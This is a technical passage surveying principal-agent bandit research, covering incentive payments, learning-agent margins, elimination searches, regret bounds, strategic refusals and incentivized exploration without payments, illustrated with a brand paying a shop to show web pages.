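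Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, offer random payments on all arms at once. If the agent picks arm i, then μᵢ + bᵢ ≥ μⱼ + bⱼ for every other arm j, so each choice adds K − 1 inequalities. Since these involve only differences between rewards, the estimator sets μ₁ to 0 and takes any vector of rewards that satisfies all the inequalities. If a vector is off by β in some entry, a random offer rules it out with probability at least αβ², for some constant α > 0. In the proof, α shrinks exponentially with the number of arms and is below 1/256 for ten arms.

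The principal then pays the estimated difference in reward between the agent's favourite arm and the target, plus a buffer of 2β because each estimate can be off by β. Dogan and colleagues state a regret of order √(n ln n), but the buffer seems too large for that. It shrinks roughly like 1/√η, where η is the number of random offers so far. Over the horizon, the buffers add up to order n/√η and the random offers add order η, so the total is at least of order n^(2/3) for any choice of η.

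### Why a learning agent needs a margin

While an agent is still learning, its estimates differ from the true means and keep changing. In the earlier example with 400 visitors to each page, the true click rates differ by only 0.10, but the payment must be 0.25 to lower the bound on the shop's chance of refusing page 1 to about 1 in 10,000.

Binary search can locate the shop's current estimates more precisely than that, but searching changes them. Suppose the brand has narrowed the smallest payment that gets page 1 shown to between 0.100 and 0.101. The shop refuses the next offer and shows page 2, and the visitor clicks. Page 2's average rises by 0.4/401, or about 0.001, which can push the smallest sufficient payment above the range, so that every later offer within the range fails.

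### Estimating rewards from imperfect choices

In their paper on learning agents, Dogan and colleagues adapt the estimator to an agent that sometimes picks the wrong arm. Wrong choices can make the inequalities contradict each other, so the principal adds a slack variable for each round. This variable measures how far the chosen arm falls short of the best one under the candidate rewards. The principal then picks the candidate rewards with the smallest total slack, which is a linear program that a computer can solve easily.

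For example, suppose the shop accepts offers of 0.105 and 0.11 for page 1 but mistakenly refuses 0.12. No single difference in click rates is consistent with all three choices. The total slack is smallest when the difference is between 0.105 and 0.11, close to the true 0.10, because the two correct choices outweigh the wrong one.

The agent's mistakes determine how fast this estimator improves. A random offer exposes an error of β with probability of order β², and the slack it then adds is of order β. After η random offers, the wrong candidate therefore has extra slack of order β³η. But under the error rate that Dogan and colleagues assume for the agent, its mistakes add slack of order √(t ln t) to the true rewards as well. The principal makes random offers in roughly t^(1/2 + w) of the first t rounds, with w below 1/4, so it can exclude an error of β only when β³·t^w exceeds about √(ln t).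 The buffer is accordingly

2β_t = 2B·√(ln(2t))/t^(w/3),

where B is a constant. With w just below 1/4, the buffer shrinks like t^(−1/12), apart from the logarithm, and halving it takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. Summing over rounds gives a regret of order n^(11/12), up to a logarithmic factor and an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent.

The constant B is so large that this result describes only growth rates. B is at least 54 even for two arms, so the buffer exceeds the entire range of the agent's mean rewards for more than 10³⁵ rounds.

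Besides paying too little, the principal can pay for the wrong arm. Dogan and colleagues bound the probability that its target in round t is not the best one by

K/t + c_K/√(t ln(2t)),

where c_K depends on the number of arms and on the agent's error rate. The first term comes from the principal's estimates of its own rewards and the second from its estimates of the agent's. For two arms and t = 10,000, the bound is about 0.1%.

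The proposition can't be true for every problem, because the bound does not depend on how close the arms are. Suppose two arms differ by 0.001 in the principal's reward and are otherwise equal. After 5,000 plays of each, with σ = 1/2, the principal's average rewards for the two arms will be in the wrong order about 46% of the time. The proposition needs the extra condition that the best target leads by more than the estimation errors. The regret bound should hold without it, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal targets reduces the reward by no more than the estimation errors, which the buffer already covers.

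### A search that allows for moving estimates

Liu and Ratliff get much lower regret by replacing most of the random offers with targeted searches. Their agent always picks the arm with the largest empirical mean plus payment, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a set of active arms that may still have the largest joint reward. In each phase, it searches for the payment that gets the agent to pick each active arm, adds a margin, and then pays the agent to pick that arm many times in a row.

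The principal uses a binary search, but after each refusal it immediately repeats the last offer the agent accepted. If the agent accepts it again, the search continues. If the agent refuses it, the smallest sufficient payment has moved above the search range, so the search stops and returns the repeated offer plus a correction for the recent changes in the averages. Liu and Ratliff call the repeated offer an asymmetric check because it follows only refusals.

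The search takes at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. The payment it returns is always above the smallest payment at that moment, by at most

4/n + ⌈log₂ n⌉/Nᵢ + 2/minⱼ Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the number of times the agent has played arm j. Without the check, the principal would have to allow for a rise in the favourite's average after every refusal, and the last term would grow by a factor of order ln n.

### The margin for a whole phase

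The payment also has to work throughout the run that follows, while the agent's averages go on changing. Liu and Ratliff therefore raise it by 4C_m + 1/Z_m in phase m, up to a cap of 1 + 1/n, which always secures the arm. Here

C_m = √(ln(4Kn/δ)/(2T_{m−1})),

and T_{m−1} is the number of plays that each active arm received in the previous phase's runs. C_m is the Hoeffding width for T_{m−1} plays, with a union bound over arms, rounds, both directions and the two parties' estimates. If all the bounds hold, an active arm's average stays within C_m of its true mean and so moves by at most 2C_m during the phase. The target's average can fall by that much while the highest average rises by as much, which explains the factor of four. The term 1/Z_m covers the last play of the search, and Z_m is a number of plays defined below.

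With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then plays the intended arm in every round of every run. The bound for comparing two arms covers only one choice.

The number of plays per active arm in phase m is the larger of 2^(2m+5)·ln(4Kn/δ) and the number of active arms times ln n. The first term is always the larger with up to 128 arms. In that case T_{m−1} = 2^(2m+3)·ln(4Kn/δ), and the logarithms cancel:

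4C_m = 4·√(1/2^(2m+4)) = 2^(−m).

The margin halves from one phase to the next, while the number of plays per arm quadruples. The table shows the phases for ten pages and a million visitors, with δ = 1/n.

| Phase | Plays per active page | Margin 4C_m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,009 | none needed, as the payment is just over 1 |
| 2 | 16,036 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 64,143 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 256,573 | 0.0625 |

By phase 3, the search error is about 0.001 if all pages are still active, so the margin accounts for nearly all of the overpayment. If all ten pages stay active to the end, the margins add up to about 130,000 clicks, while √(Kn ln(Kn)), which gives the order of the regret, is only about 12,700. With 10,000 visitors, the brand would not finish the first phase and would pay the full price of a click for nearly every visitor.

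### Paying for arms that nobody wants

Standard elimination drops an arm for good once the data show it is worse, which would ruin the later searches here. An arm with a low joint reward can still be the agent's favourite, so the agent may play that arm whenever it refuses an offer. If the arm has been played only a few times, one new reward can greatly change its average, and hence the smallest payment for every other arm.

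Liu and Ratliff therefore pay for some plays of every eliminated arm in each phase. With A active and B eliminated arms, each eliminated arm gets

Z_m = √(A·T_{m−1}/B)

plays, with B replaced by 1 if it is zero. This choice balances two costs. The extra plays number B·Z_m, which is √(A·B·T_{m−1}). The remaining search error is of order 1/Z_m in each of about A·T_m rounds, which adds up to the same order. If five pages are active and five eliminated in phase 3 of the example, each eliminated page gets about 127 plays and each active page 64,143.

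The principal can't see the agent's average rewards, so it uses the agent's choices to compare the arms' joint rewards and decide which arms to eliminate. To test arm i in phase m, it offers 1 + v̂ᵢ + 1.5·2^(−m) on arm i, 1 + v̂ⱼ on each other active arm j, and nothing on eliminated arms, where v̂ⱼ is the principal's own average reward from arm j. The added 1 keeps the agent from choosing an eliminated arm. The agent therefore picks the active arm with the largest estimated joint reward, μ̂ⱼ + v̂ⱼ, after adding 1.5·2^(−m) to arm i's, where μ̂ⱼ is the agent's average reward from arm j. If the agent picks another arm, arm i's estimated joint reward is at least 1.5·2^(−m) below that arm's, and the principal eliminates arm i.

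The estimated differences between joint rewards are now accurate to within half of 2^(−m). The test therefore always keeps the best arm and removes every arm whose joint reward is more than 2·2^(−m) below the best.

With δ = 1/n, the expected regret is of order √(Kn ln(Kn)), plus a term of order K·(ln n)². The main term arises because phase m has a number of rounds proportional to 4^m and the principal overpays by about 2^(−m) per round, so the loss grows like 2^m, or the square root of the number of rounds. The usual worst-case lower bound of order √(Kn) also applies, because even a principal that knows the smallest payments still faces a bandit problem whose means are the joint rewards. The algorithm keeps paying for eliminated arms, so its regret is not logarithmic even when the gaps are large. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether logarithmic regret is possible for this agent.

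### When the agent sometimes ignores the payment

Liu and Ratliff also allow the agent to depart occasionally from its empirically best arm, and a single departure can spoil a search. The principal therefore repeats each search, about 36 times per arm and phase when n = 1,000,000 and δ = 1/n. With high probability, at least one of these repetitions has no departures, but the principal can't tell which.

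It tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest, moving to the next one when refusals become more frequent than departures can explain. If it settles on a payment below the one from the undisturbed search, it saves money and still gets enough plays. It also repeats each elimination test and uses the majority answer.

Departures also raise the margin. In the simpler model, the agent never plays an eliminated arm during the long runs, so that arm's average stays fixed. With departures, the average can move anywhere within its confidence width, which is of order 1/√Z after Z plays, whereas a single play can change it only by order 1/Z. Overpayments then add up to order n/√Z, and the extra plays add regret of order Z. Balancing the two requires about n^(2/3) plays of eliminated arms, and the regret is of order K^(1/3)·(n ln n)^(2/3). It is not known whether the exponent of n can be lowered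 from 2/3 to 1/2.

Dogan and colleagues assume an agent that picks the truly best arm except for occasional mistakes. For this agent, a third version of the algorithm brings the regret back to order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors. Repeated searches take only a logarithmic number of rounds per arm, while the estimator based on random payments takes more than √n. The table compares the models. Its figures for a million rounds include only the power of n, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of arms.

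| Arm the agent usually picks | Departures | Source | Principal's regret | Power of n at a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly best | none | *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* | √(Kn ln n) | 1,000 |
| Truly best | occasional | Dogan and colleagues | about n^(11/12) | 316,000 |
| Truly best | occasional | Liu and Ratliff | √(Kn)·(ln n)² | 1,000 |
| Empirically best | none | Liu and Ratliff | √(Kn ln(Kn)) | 1,000 |
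| Empirically best | occasional | Liu and Ratliff | K^(1/3)·(n ln n)^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Any, with regret of order √t over every stretch | any that keep this regret | Scheid and colleagues | about n^(3/4) | 31,600 |

If the arms share features, searching for a separate payment for each one wastes rounds. Liu and Ratliff narrow a region for the agent's d coefficients instead. They pick the two arms whose difference in reward is most uncertain and pay enough on both that the agent chooses one of them. They then remove the part of the region that is inconsistent with the choice, but keep a strip beyond each cut because the agent chooses by its current estimate, not the true coefficients. The regret is of order d^(4/3)·n^(2/3), up to logarithms, compared with d√n for an agent that knows its coefficients.

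### When the principal sees the rewards

Payments can be much smaller if the principal sees what the agent sees. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, customers arrive one after another, and each prefers the arm with the highest average reward so far. The platform sees the same averages and chooses an arm by the UCB1 rule. It pays the customer the difference between the highest average and the chosen arm's average, so it pays nothing when the customer already prefers that arm.

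The UCB rule limits these payments. If it picks arm a while the customer prefers arm g, then μ̂ₐ + wₐ ≥ μ̂_g + w_g, where w is each arm's confidence width. The payment μ̂_g − μ̂ₐ is therefore at most wₐ. In round 10,000, the platform pays at most 0.429 to have a customer try a page with 100 earlier plays. The payments over all rounds total at most 2√(2Kn ln n). A principal that cannot see the rewards must instead add a margin like wₐ to every payment. Earlier work with finitely many arms achieved logarithmic regret and logarithmic total compensation.

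With infinitely many arms, the algorithm runs on a finite grid of them. If the arms lie on a line and similar arms have similar rewards, a grid of about n^(1/3) arms balances the regret from missing the best arm between grid points against the regret from learning which grid arm is best. Regret and total payments are then both of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In d dimensions, the exponent of n in both becomes (d + 1)/(d + 2).

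### Agents that refuse on purpose

A patient agent can exploit a search for the smallest payment it will accept. Suppose the shop would accept 0.10 for page 1 but refuses every offer below 0.20 during the brand's binary search. The shop loses less than 0.10 in each of at most 14 rounds by refusing. The brand then concludes that it must pay 0.20 for page 1 and still finds this worthwhile. Over the rest of the 10,000 rounds, the shop collects an extra 0.10 per round, which adds up to nearly 1,000 clicks' worth of payments.

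Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study an agent that plans ahead in this way. The agent has a private type that changes at random from round to round, and it can misreport this type. The principal sees the reports and its own rewards but not the agent's actions. They assume that the agent discounts future rewards, and use a delay to make manipulation unprofitable.

Delay helps because it reduces what the shop can gain by refusing an acceptable offer. If the shop values each round at 99% of the one before, an extra 0.10 clicks per round starting now is worth 10 clicks today. If its answers affect payments only after 1,000 rounds, the same gain is worth 0.0004 clicks today, so the shop has no reason to refuse an offer that exceeds its true minimum by more than 0.0004 clicks. Because the agent then acts almost as if only the current round mattered, Wu and colleagues can estimate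 its reward functions with a procedure similar to binary search and obtain regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. The argument fails for an agent that values the distant future as much as the present.

### Steering exploration without payments

A platform that knows more than its users may also be able to get them to explore through recommendations alone. Earlier methods assumed that the platform and its users share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about the rewards before any data arrive, and that the platform can use it to design its recommendations. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement by relying on low regret.

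The analysis uses swap regret, which measures how much better the recommendations would have done if the platform had consistently replaced each recommended arm with some other arm. If swap regret is near zero, no other arm would have been noticeably better on average over the rounds in which the platform recommended arm i. A user who does not know their place in the sequence faces this average, so following the advice is nearly the best they can do, whatever they believe about the rewards.

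Users may know their position roughly, but their uncertainty has to span somewhat more than √n positions, for example about 500 either way for customer number 113,495. Ramalingam and colleagues also require users to believe that each arm has a reasonable chance of being the best and that rewards change only slowly. The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which each user expects the others to follow the advice too.

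Such advice can fail when users have private information. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two arms whose rewards are drawn once and then stay fixed. The first reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each user privately sees the full history with probability 1/2. The first user picks arm 1, which has the higher expected reward. If it returns more than 0.4, an informed user has no reason to try arm 2. The platform can't tell who is informed, so if it may recommend only what every user would willingly follow, it never recommends arm 2 in that case.

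In this example, the platform can still learn the better arm if it sends messages more general than recommendations. Chakarov and colleagues assume only that users avoid any arm that is clearly inferior given what they know. They also construct problems with private information in which no messages suffice. In other problems they construct, which lack a common prior, recommendations work, but success is impossible under the weaker assumption about users.

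The model excludes payments, but in the two-arm example a single payment would be enough. Arm 2 has an expected reward of 0.4 and arm 1 returns at most 1, so a payment of just over 0.6 would persuade any user who maximises expected reward to try arm 2 once. If users never try arm 2 when arm 1 returns more than 0.4, they lose an average of 0.072 per round, so the payment is worthwhile if more than about nine users are still to come.
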